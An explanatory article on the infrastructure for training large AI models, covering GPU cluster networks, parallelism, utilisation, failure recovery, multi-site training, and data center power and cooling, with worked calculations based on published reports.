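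Suppose each switch has $k$ ports. A bottom switch uses half of them for GPUs and half for the layer above, so that as much data can leave it as comes in. Only the top switches use all their ports to connect downwards. The largest possible network is then

$$\text{two layers: } \frac{k^2}{2} \text{ GPUs} \qquad\qquad \text{three layers: } \frac{k^3}{4} \text{ GPUs}$$

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each with an 800 Gb/s network card. A current switch handles 51.2 terabits per second, enough for 64 ports at 800 Gb/s. Two layers of these switches can connect 2,048 GPUs, and three layers can connect 65,536, which is still fewer than the cluster needs.

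The same switch can instead run as 512 ports of 100 Gb/s each. With $k = 512$, two layers can connect 131,072 GPUs. Every network card splits its 800 Gb/s over eight separate trees, called planes, so no GPU loses bandwidth. Compared with a three-layer network, this design needs three-fifths as many switches and two-thirds as many optical parts. When a link between the two layers fails, a server loses 0.4% of its capacity instead of 3%, and a broken link at the network card no longer stops the training job.

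*NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) also recommends few layers, many planes and switches with many ports. Nvidia sells such equipment, so its recommendation alone would be weak evidence. But Google Cloud describes the same basic layout for Virgo, the network that joins its TPU 8t pods, and Google designs its own systems.

Meta's network for more than 100,000 GPUs has three layers of switches, according to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025): one for each rack, one that joins the racks of a zone, and one that joins the zones. The network also connects buildings, since a cluster of this size "inevitably spans multiple datacenter (DC) buildings", according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). To save money, engineers often give the upper layers less capacity than the lower ones. In Meta's network, the links between zones can carry only 1/2.8 of what the GPUs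 could send, so if every GPU sent data to another zone at once, the transfer would take 2.8 times as long as one within a zone. In the network that trained Llama 3, it would have taken seven times as long.

Most Ethernet clusters send data using RoCE, a protocol that lets a network card write directly into another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. In its usual form, RoCE sends all of a connection's data along one path, and if a packet is lost, the sender resends that packet and everything after it. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (2026) calls this "fundamentally insufficient for large-scale training". It presents MRC, an open specification for a replacement that spreads each connection's packets over many paths and planes and quickly switches away from a failed one.

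### How long it takes to move 10 gigabytes

The table shows how long one chip would need to send ten gigabytes, a fortieth of the standard example's parameters at 16 bits, over various links. Advertised speeds aren't directly comparable, because Nvidia adds both directions together for its scale-up links, so the one-way speed is half the advertised one. Network card speeds are in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. The two units are easy to confuse, and StorageReview lists Nvidia's latest card at 1.6 terabytes per second when the correct figure is 1.6 terabits.

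| Link | One-way speed (gigabytes per second) | Time for 10 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU to its own HBM | 19,200 | 0.5 milliseconds |
| GPU to GPU in a Rubin NVL72 rack | 1,500 | 6.7 milliseconds |
| GPU to GPU in a GB200 NVL72 rack | 900 | 11 milliseconds |
| Vera CPU to its Rubin GPUs | 900 | 11 milliseconds |
| Rubin's network card (1,600 Gb/s) | 200 | 50 milliseconds |
| GB300's network card (800 Gb/s) | 100 | 100 milliseconds |
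| GB200's network card (400 Gb/s) | 50 | 200 milliseconds |
| A100's network card, 2020 (200 Gb/s) | 25 | 400 milliseconds |
| Office connection (1 Gb/s) | 0.125 | 80 seconds |

The GB200 figures are based on Nvidia's figure of 1.8 TB/s for both directions combined and the 400 Gb/s network card that SemiAnalysis lists. In that generation, transfers out of the rack were 18 times slower than transfers within it. With Rubin, they are 7.5 times slower, because Nvidia has sped up the network card more than the links inside the rack.

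These times are lower limits because they assume that nothing else uses the link and leave out the delay before the first data arrive, which matters most for short messages. In Meta's network, compared with the delay within a rack, that delay is 7 times as long between racks in the same zone, 15 times between zones and 30 times between buildings.

### CPUs, storage and optical cables

CPUs run the operating system, prepare the data and send the AI chips their next instructions. A Vera Rubin rack has one CPU for every two GPUs. Each CPU has up to 1.5 terabytes of its own memory, which the GPUs can use for data that doesn't fit in their HBM.

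Storage holds the training text and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. Houston's design gives storage a separate network, so that reading files doesn't slow traffic between GPUs. Each group of 1,120 GPUs has a 2.5-petabyte file system that can read 490 gigabytes per second. If every GPU requested 10 gigabytes at once, the reads would take about 23 seconds, far longer than a transfer from another GPU. This delay matters little for training text because text is compact. At about four bytes per token, the standard example's 20 trillion tokens take up 80 terabytes, which this file system could read in under three minutes.

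Optical cables carry data as light over distances that copper can't cover, such as between rows of racks or between buildings. A transceiver at each end converts electrical signals to light and back. A large cluster has several links per GPU, so it needs hundreds of thousands of transceivers, which use power that could otherwise go to the chips. Oracle (2025) advertises simpler transceivers to save power, and Nvidia's newest Ethernet switches have the optical parts built in.

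### How fast clusters have grown

Pilz and colleagues produced the most thorough public history of these machines. They ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to find about 2,500 possible systems in more than 20,000 web pages from the results. They added entries from the Top500 list of supercomputers, Epoch AI's database of notable models and Chinese sources, then looked up the details by hand. This gave 501 systems for 2019 to 2025. To measure growth, they used only the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating.

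The speed of these leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year (1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 2.5). The right-hand column of the table extends the trends from Colossus to 2030.

| Measure | Growth per year | Colossus, March 2025 | Extrapolation to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | 2.5 times | 2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^22 |
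| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 times | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 2.0 times | 300 megawatts | 9 gigawatts |

GPT-3's two-week training run in 2020 would have taken less than two hours on Colossus, according to Epoch AI. Companies accounted for most of the increase. Their leading systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for those of governments and universities, and their share of total performance in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The United States had about 75% of the total in March 2025 and China 15%. Throughout the period, the largest company systems were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required.

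The growth rate depends on measuring the top ten systems and starting in 2019. Colossus was a little over 50 times as fast as Summit, the leader six years earlier, which is growth of only about 1.9 times a year. The top ten as a whole grew faster because the other machines started from a lower level than Summit, which was unusually large for its time. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that several systems from 2017 and 2018 lie well above their trend line, and that including them would probably lower the estimated growth in chip numbers.

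The dataset also covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and its coverage varies widely by company. It includes about 43% of Meta's H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's chips. Companies like to announce their largest machines, so the top ten is probably more complete than the rest, but it could easily be missing a large TPU system.

Later data suggest faster growth, but not conclusively. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that computing capacity at the largest single AI data center had grown 3.3 times a year since August 2024. That rate comes from only ten record-holders, and when Epoch AI varied the data within their likely errors, the results ranged from 2.3 to 5.1, which includes Pilz and colleagues' 2.5. Epoch AI also measured the 8-bit speed of sites, while Pilz and colleagues measured the 16-bit speed of clusters. The largest data center may not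 contain the largest cluster, since its owner may divide the chips among several jobs. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

### Oracle's 16 zettaflops

In October 2025, Oracle announced Zettascale10, a cluster design with up to 800,000 Nvidia GPUs in data centers within a two-kilometre radius. It gave the peak performance as 16 zettaFLOPS (16 × 10^21 FLOP/s), which is 20 petaFLOPS per GPU. heise online's *Zettascale10* notes that Oracle reached this total by adding up the 4-bit speeds of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

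Nvidia's figure of 20 petaflop/s also assumes sparsity, which developers rarely use in training. Without sparsity, a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 rack reaches 10 petaflop/s at 4 bits, and one in the newer GB300 rack reaches 15. Throughput falls further at higher precision.

| Way of counting | Petaflop/s per GPU | Zettaflop/s for 800,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, sparse (Oracle's figure) | 20 | 16 |
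| 4-bit, dense, GB300 | 15 | 12 |
| 4-bit, dense, GB200 | 10 | 8 |
| 8-bit, dense, GB200 | 5 | 4 |
| 16-bit, dense, GB200 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 64-bit, as in the Top500 list | 0.04 | 0.032 |

At 8 bits, the full cluster would match about 2 million H100s, but it would run at a quarter of its headline speed of 16 zettaflop/s. No training run reaches peak speed either, and Pilz and colleagues assume that runs achieve 40% of it on average. Training the standard example would take 25 minutes at the headline speed and a little over four hours at 40% of the dense 8-bit speed, if the job could be spread over 800,000 chips at all.

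Different ways of counting also distort comparisons between companies. Google's Virgo network can connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips with a combined 4-bit speed of 1.69 zettaflop/s, and Oracle's design looks more than nine times as fast. If Oracle's design used GB200 chips and its speed were counted without sparsity, it would be less than five times as fast and would need six times as many chips as Google's.

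Oracle's figure of 800,000 was also a target. The design's first site is the campus in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle runs for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that in May 2026 Abilene had the equivalent of about 510,000 H100s in operation, or 1 zettaflop/s at 8 bits.

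## How does a cluster train one model?

A model has to fit in memory before a cluster can train it, and training takes about eight times as much memory as the 16-bit parameters alone. *ZeRO* (2019) set out the usual way of counting, which gives 16 bytes per parameter when the chips multiply in 16 bits and update the parameters with Adam. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks the total down:

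- 2 bytes for the parameter in the 16-bit form that the chips multiply
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which is the correction that the backward pass calculates
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit copy of the parameter, which keeps small corrections from disappearing in rounding
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps for each parameter

The 32-bit copy and the averages make up the optimiser state, which takes 12 bytes per parameter. At a total of 16 bytes per parameter, the standard example of 200 billion parameters needs 3.2 terabytes, or at least 40 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Some software also keeps a 32-bit copy of the gradients, according to Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, which brings the total to 20 bytes per parameter and the minimum to 50 chips.

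The chips also have to store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass will use. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts them at 5.6 terabytes for a text of about 8,000 tokens in Llama 3 405B, compared with 7.3 terabytes for everything else. By Hugging Face's formula, about nine-tenths of those activations are attention's comparisons between tokens. Most training software now discards these comparisons and recomputes them during the backward pass, which leaves roughly 0.6 terabytes. Engineers can discard the other activations too, but recomputing all of them repeats the whole forward pass, so training takes 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6.

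### Dividing up a training step

Forty H100s could barely hold the example model in memory, and at a realistic speed they would need about 48 years to train it. Developers instead use thousands of chips and divide the work among them in several ways at once.

| Method | What each chip or group holds | What they exchange | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and part of the batch | Gradients, once per step | Scale-out |
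| Sharded optimiser state | A share of the optimiser state | Gradients and updated parameters, once per step | Scale-out |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Token vectors, between one group of layers and the next | Scale-out |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every matrix | Partial results, in every layer | Scale-up |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Token vectors, to the experts and back | Scale-up if possible |

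Suppose 24,000 H100s train the standard example in batches of 16 million tokens. The engineers set up 375 copies of the model, each on eight servers with eight chips apiece. With data parallelism, each copy processes a different part of the batch, about 43,000 tokens, or about five texts of 8,192 tokens. The copies have to apply the same correction to stay identical, so they add up their gradients at the end of each step.

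The usual operation for this is an all-reduce, which leaves the sum on every chip. In a ring all-reduce, each of $n$ chips cuts its $S$ bytes of gradients into $n$ pieces. For $n-1$ rounds, every chip sends one piece to its right-hand neighbour, which adds its own numbers. Each chip then has one finished piece, and the finished pieces travel around the ring for another $n-1$ rounds. Every round moves $1/n$ of the data, so

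$$\text{data sent per chip} = \frac{2(n-1)}{n} \times S$$

This is $S$ for two chips and never reaches $2S$, however many chips join. In the example, each chip holds a 64th of the model, so it has 6.25 gigabytes of gradients. It sends about 12.5 gigabytes, which takes a quarter of a second over a 400 Gb/s network card. The step takes about two seconds, and the chips can send the last layers' gradients while they are still working on earlier layers, so most of this traffic adds no time to the step. But the number of rounds grows with the ring, to 748 here, and each round adds a short delay.

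Without sharding, all 375 copies would store the same optimiser state. If the chips that hold the same part of the model divide its optimiser state among themselves, each needs 12.6 gigabytes instead of 50. Sharding the state this way adds no traffic. After the first half of the all-reduce, each chip has the summed gradients for one piece. It updates the parameters of that piece, and the second half of the all-reduce then distributes the new parameters instead of the gradients.

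Engineers can also shard the parameters and gradients, but the chips must then fetch each layer's parameters before using them. If the chips fetch them in both the forward and backward passes, traffic rises by half. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) describes this in its course slides as trading communication for memory. When training Llama 3, Meta avoided the second fetch by keeping the parameters in memory after the forward pass.

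Inside each server, tensor parallelism gives every chip an eighth of each matrix. The chips must combine their partial results in every layer before continuing, so Argonne advises in its slides that this method be kept within a server. In Llama 3 405B, the token vectors for one text of 8,192 tokens take up 268 megabytes, and each of eight chips must send 470 megabytes to combine them. On GB200 chips running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, the forward arithmetic for one layer takes about 6.6 milliseconds. One exchange takes 0.5 milliseconds over the scale-up network but 9.4 milliseconds over the network cards, longer than the arithmetic.

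Pipeline parallelism divides the layers among the eight servers of a copy. Each server passes only the output of its last layer to the next server, so the scale-out network is fast enough. The cost is idle time, because the last server has nothing to do until the first text has gone through the other seven. With $p$ stages and $m$ texts,

$$\frac{\text{idle time}}{\text{working time}} = \frac{p-1}{m}$$

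For eight stages and five texts, this ratio is 7/5, so the chips would be idle more than half the time. Meta reduced the idle time by giving each stage several separate blocks of layers, which divides the ratio by the number of blocks. A larger batch also reduces idle time. Hugging Face says batches usually range from 4 million to 60 million tokens, and at 60 million each copy would get about 20 texts. But the model learns less from each token when batches are very large, which limits how many chips can work efficiently on one run.

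Expert parallelism, which applies only to mixture-of-experts models, places different experts on different chips. In every mixture-of-experts layer, the chips have to send tokens to their experts and collect the results, and they have little arithmetic to do during these exchanges. In DeepSeek-V3, each token uses only about one parameter in 18, and Nvidia reports that the exchanges can take up to 60% of training time if engineers don't optimise them. The developer Reflection kept the exchanges within NVL72 racks when it trained Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the rest as spares.

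### Utilisation and training time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that goes into the model's own arithmetic. It excludes recomputed activations, because they make the chips busier without finishing the job sooner. The number of days a training run takes is then

$$\text{days} = \frac{6ND}{\text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{utilisation} \times 86{,}400}$$

One H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak would take about 1,900 years to train the standard example, and 24,000 of them would take about 29 days.

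The chips lose the rest of their capacity in many ways. They wait for data, for their turn in the pipeline and for the slowest chip in their group. They also spend time on work other than matrix multiplication. Nvidia measured that matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time in Llama 3 405B but less than 50% in DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's small experts produce small matrices, which the chips process less efficiently. In Beam's training, one routine for rescaling vectors used so much of each chip that it delayed data transfers, and replacing it shortened each step by 10%. Meta saw throughput vary by 1–2% with the time of day because midday heat slowed its GPUs.

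Meta reached 38–43% utilisation with Llama 3 in 2024. Recent reports mostly give lower figures. *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes small Turkish models trained on H100s. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) checks reported figures against hardware counters.

| Training run | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, dense | 8,000 to 16,000 | 38–43% |
| Mecellem, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, dense | up to 400 | 19–21% |
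| Mixture-of-experts jobs in the hardware-counter study | 1,536 | 18% |
| Beam, mixture-of-experts | 6,144 | 21% steady, 18% average |

The standard example is a large, dense model, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. At Beam's average of 18%, the same 24,000 H100s would take 65 days to train it.

Utilisation figures are easy to get wrong. The hardware-counter study found that Megatron-LM, a widely used training program, overcounted the FLOP of one mixture-of-experts model about threefold. The figure also depends on which peak is used. Nvidia reports 1,048 trillion FLOP/s per GB200 GPU in a DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, which is 42% of the chip's 16-bit peak but 21% of its 8-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that 4-bit training can exceed 100% utilisation when measured against the 16-bit peak. Beam's utilisation fell to 7.7% in training on texts of up to 512,000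 tokens, but Reflection's count left out attention, which is a large part of the work at that length.

Beam's training run can also be used to check the formula. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens with 6,144 GB300s. Reflection takes each chip's peak as 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. At 18% utilisation, the formula gives a training time of 15.5 days, but the run took 21.9 days. Most of the difference is time when the cluster made no lasting progress, which utilisation doesn't measure.

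### Failures and checkpoints

When all the chips work in lockstep, one failure can stop the whole job. In 2024, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a job on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every 30 minutes. Estimates from newer data range from 18 to 50 minutes.

| Basis | Observed rate | Time between stops at 100,000 chips |
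|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 419 in 54 days | 30 minutes |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 50 minutes |
| Beam, 6,144 GPUs | 103 in 21.9 days | 19 minutes |
| Meta's own figure for 100,000 GPUs | – | 18 minutes |

The 50-minute figure is based on an assumed eight GPUs per server. Beam's rate probably overstates the problem at larger scale, because it includes power failures and expired login credentials, which can stop a job of any size.

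After a failure, the job restarts from its latest checkpoint. Each failure wastes the time spent restarting and the work done since that checkpoint, which is on average half the interval between checkpoints. A Beam checkpoint takes up 7.7 terabytes, or about 15 bytes per parameter. Reflection saved one every 250 steps while training continued. After a failure, the median time to the next training step was 9.7 minutes, but the chips took about another 34 minutes to reach 90% of their normal speed. Before Reflection relaunched the job with a set of fixes, only 73% of the elapsed time went into lasting progress. The share was 92% for the final fifth of the steps.

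Other developers have done better on clusters of this size or larger. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports up to 97% effective training time in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, and Meta achieved 95–97% on about 32,000. Restarting also takes longer with 100,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* reports that setting up the connections between chips takes 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds for 98,000, and that a full restart takes up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that leaves only 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

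Meta lets the other copies of the model keep training when one fails. The repaired copy fetches the current parameters and optimiser state from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero in the step when it rejoins. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3, which would raise effective training time to 80%. Meta checked the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs and found no significant harm.

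The gain from this method depends on the failure rate. If a job on 100,000 GPUs failed only every 50 minutes, as Meta's data from the smaller job imply, ordinary restarts would leave 80% of the time for training. But the 44% figure leaves out the work lost since the last checkpoint. Meta normally saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, so a job that failed every 18 minutes would have to save much more often to make steady progress.

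For even larger clusters, the evidence comes from simulations. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigns overlapping parts of the data to groups of chips so that other groups can cover for one that fails. With up to 600,000 simulated GPUs, training takes 40–50% less time than with plain duplication, but the chips still do two to three times the normal amount of computation.

Some faulty chips keep running and return wrong numbers. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Meta traced one case to 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, that had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Finding the machine that caused such an error took Meta from several hours to several days.

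### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model has to write the text it trains on, whereas in pre-training that text already exists. Generation takes 60–80% of the time, according to *BatchGen* (2026), and a few very long answers can delay everything else. If the same chips alternate between generating and training, most of them sit idle until the longest answer is finished. *Miles v0.1* (2026) notes that this is worst in tasks with long texts or software tools.

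Developers can avoid the wait by using separate groups of chips for generation and training, both running all the time. The model then trains on answers from a slightly older version of itself, so developers limit how many updates old an answer can be, as *DORA* (2026) describes. In a test in *MOLT* (2026), training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs for 12,000 updates took 69 hours this way, compared with 165 hours when generation and training took turns. Halfway through, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was almost the same, at 48.8% and 48.9%. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a compromise in which separate groups of chips wait for each other at every update.

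Reflection used the continuous method for Beam on about 10,500 GPUs, and about 80% of them generated text. In four weeks the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Many of these attempts involved programs, which Reflection ran in isolated environments on more than 20 other clusters in four regions. The chips that generate text need new parameters from the training chips, about a terabyte per update for Beam at 16 bits per parameter, but they don't have to exchange gradients. Much of this work can therefore run outside the tightly connected cluster that pre-training needs.

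### Training across several sites

Pilz and colleagues argue that limited power at any one site may push companies to spread a training run over several sites. Suppose two sites each have half of the 24,000 H100s. Each site first adds up its own gradients and then exchanges the 400-gigabyte result with the other. For the exchange to finish within a two-second step, the connection has to carry 1.6 terabits per second in each direction, which is only as much as the network card of a single Rubin GPU carries. With batches of 60 million tokens, a step takes 7.6 seconds and the connection has to carry about 0.4 terabits per second. Distance adds little delay, since light takes only about 6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles through fibre.

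A company with its own fibre can therefore train across two sites in the ordinary way, although a failure at either can stop both. SemiAnalysis reported that Google had trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centers, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to train across several campuses. According to GeekWire, Microsoft connected its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, in 2025. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes "a network of sites supporting that one job", which is a statement of purpose rather than a measured result from a training run.

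Over an internet connection of 5 Gb/s, each exchange would take more than 10 minutes. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, makes exchanges rarer. Each of $M$ sites trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and then the sites average the changes in their parameters $\theta$:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{start}} - \theta_m\right)$$

They treat $\Delta$ as a gradient, use it to update the shared starting point, and continue from there. If they do this every 24 steps, average traffic falls by a factor of 24, but the traffic still comes all at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them one at a time while training continues. With 24 fragments, the standard example would need about 67 Gb/s.

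*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that also lets the sites train without staying synchronized. A coordinating program merges the fragments from whichever sites are ready, so a slow or broken site doesn't delay the others. Google simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. With eight independent groups, the cluster did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training that drops failed groups and continues. The method can also combine different types of TPU in one run.

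A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens under these simulated failures scored an average of 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 69.7 for conventional training. The largest model in the paper had 9 billion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four US regions, over connections of 2–5 Gb/s, matched the quality of training at a single site. These models are far smaller than the standard example, so how well the method works for the largest models is uncertain. The method also doesn't change the amount of arithmetic, so spreading a run over several sites still takes as many chips to finish in the same time.

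## What is an AI data center?

Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more nearby buildings that share a hardware owner or facility operator and run hardware specialised for AI. As a rule of thumb, it counts buildings as nearby if they are within 10 kilometres of each other. Legal definitions set the boundary differently.

A cluster is defined by its network and a data center by its location and ownership, so one data center can hold several clusters. For example, SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis. The company's securities filing lists one cluster there of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and a second of 110,000 GB300s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. A cluster can also span several data centers, as Microsoft intends with its linked Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta.

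The distance rule affects how many data centers a project is counted as having. OpenAI's Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, is only 20 kilometres from its site in Abilene, and Oracle owns the chips at both, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* treats it as a separate data center. Amazon's Project Rainier includes a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, and probably one in Mississippi, according to Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site*. A capacity figure for "Stargate" or "Rainier" may therefore refer to one campus or several.

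It can also be unclear which company a data center belongs to. At Abilene, the infrastructure company Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI lists the chip owner as a site's owner, even if another company owns or runs the buildings.

### Differences from an ordinary data center

The clearest difference between an AI data center and an ordinary one is power density. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses about 10 kilowatts. Nvidia's NVL72 rack takes up half a square metre of floor and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), which describes the Fairwater site in Atlanta, gives about 140 kilowatts per rack and 1,360 per row. Companies pack chips this tightly because short cables are faster, cheaper and more reliable. The Atlanta building has two storeys so that racks can be closer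 together and the cables between them shorter.

The network also differs from that of a cloud data center, which mostly runs many separate jobs for many customers. Microsoft designed Fairwater so that hundreds of thousands of GPUs can work as one machine. Each GPU has an 800 Gb/s connection to a network with only two layers of switches.

Ordinary data centers protect their servers against power cuts with batteries, generators and two separate supply lines to each machine. Microsoft leaves out all three for the GPUs at its Atlanta site because it considers the local grid reliable enough. It says the site can achieve 99.99% availability (53 minutes without power a year) for the cost of 99.9% (almost nine hours). A training job can restart from a checkpoint, so a rare power cut does less damage to it than to a payment system, for example.

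Most large AI sites have backup power. Plans for one Project Rainier site include 238 diesel generators. But diesel is hard to use as a main supply in the United States because sites that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year need a demanding permit. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale generators could reach that limit within a few hours.

Training also puts an unusual load on the grid. Thousands of chips calculate together and then wait for data together, so a whole building's power use can swing up and down. Microsoft smooths these swings by giving idle chips extra work, capping the power each GPU can draw, and storing energy on site.

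For an AI data center, access to electricity matters much more than being close to users. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York and about four times as long to reach Tokyo, while a model needs around 10 seconds to write 1,000 words. Because distance adds so little delay, companies can build where electricity is available.

### From the substation to the chip

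Electricity reaches the site at high voltage from the public grid, an on-site power plant, or both. Abilene uses grid power and its own natural gas plant. SpaceXAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, and installed batteries next to the data center.

Transformers at the substation lower the voltage for distribution around the site, and more transformers at each building lower it again, to a few hundred volts. Switchgear lets the operator disconnect a faulty section without shutting down the rest. Inside the rack, power supplies convert the alternating current to direct current at about 54 volts. Regulators beside each chip then lower the voltage to roughly one volt.

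Power is voltage times current, so a low voltage requires a very large current. At 54 volts, a 120-kilowatt rack needs about 2,200 amps. Groww's investor newsletter *Everything that is built around the chips* estimates that at this voltage, a future one-megawatt rack would need about 18,500 amps and up to 200 kilograms of copper-based hardware. The power equipment would nearly fill another rack.

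### From the chip to the outside air

Almost all of this electricity turns into heat. Fans and air conditioning can remove it from a 10-kilowatt rack, but air absorbs heat too poorly for most racks with ten times the power. In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant flows through a metal plate mounted on each chip, leaves the rack, and passes its heat to a separate loop of water. The water carries the heat out of the computer rooms, and cooling equipment releases it outdoors in one of two common ways:

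- A water-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator and moves the heat into another loop of water, which flows to a cooling tower. There, some of the water evaporates and cools the rest, as sweat cools skin.
- An air-cooled chiller also works like a refrigerator, but fans blow outside air over its coils. It evaporates no water but generally needs more electricity.

Fairwater reuses its cooling liquid in a closed loop. Microsoft says that filling the loop takes as much water as 20 homes use in a year, and that the liquid should last at least six years. Colossus 2 uses air-cooled chillers and large arrays of dry coolers, which also evaporate no water.

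Liquid cooling is typical of AI data centers but not essential. New Carlisle, one of the largest, cools its Amazon Trainium2 chips directly with air and has no large cooling plant outside, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as power densities rise.

### IT power, facility power and PUE

IT power is the electrical capacity available to servers, network equipment and storage. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. The ratio between them is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

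$$\text{PUE} = \frac{\text{facility power}}{\text{IT power}}$$

A PUE of 1 would mean that the building itself used no power. PUE is usually reported as an annual average, but engineers sizing a substation need the peak PUE, the ratio at full capacity. Peak PUE tends to be higher because cooling takes more power on hot days. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025, while an Uptime Institute survey found an average of 1.44 for sites of at least 30 megawatts. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence about a site.

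The table shows how a data center with 100 megawatts of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4 would use its power, based on Epoch AI's ratios for Nvidia's GB200 systems.

| Use | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 57.3 |
| CPUs, links and other server parts | 30.4 |
| Switches between servers, management computers and other IT equipment | 12.3 |
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 40.0 |
| Total facility power | 140.0 |

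The chips get only 41% of the total. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* also puts their share at less than half. Even at Google's excellent average PUE of 1.09, chips in the same servers would get only about 53%, because PUE counts everything inside the servers as useful IT load.

Confusing facility power with IT power makes sites look larger or smaller than they are. The Abilene campus has 1.2 gigawatts of facility power and 824 megawatts of IT power. Announcements often use facility power, and often the planned total, so their figures tend to be higher than those in Epoch AI's rankings. Both figures measure capacity. According to Epoch AI, a site's actual electricity use is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

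### Estimating a data center from above

Owners rarely publish what is inside their buildings, but cooling equipment is hard to hide. Epoch AI looks for it in satellite images, along with rows of backup generators and a substation, a combination that distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories. It estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and its fans, using specifications for hundreds of products. Then

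$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead allows for heat that comes from power supplies and lighting rather than from computers. To get from IT power to chips, Epoch AI identifies the most likely chip from the site's owner and opening date, and then divides:

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip} \times 1.74}$$

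The factor of 1.74 covers the rest of the server and the other IT equipment (1.53 × 1.14).

Suppose the images suggest 100 megawatts of IT power and the chips are Nvidia Blackwells in GB200 racks. SemiAnalysis lists 1,200 watts per chip and a dense 8-bit speed of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, which matches Nvidia's data sheet without sparsity. Each chip then needs 2,088 watts of IT power, so

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{2{,}088} \approx 48{,}000 \text{ chips} \qquad\qquad 48{,}000 \times \frac{5{,}000}{1{,}979} \approx 121{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

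The chips would fill about 665 racks. If all the chips worked on one job at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they could train the standard example in about six days.

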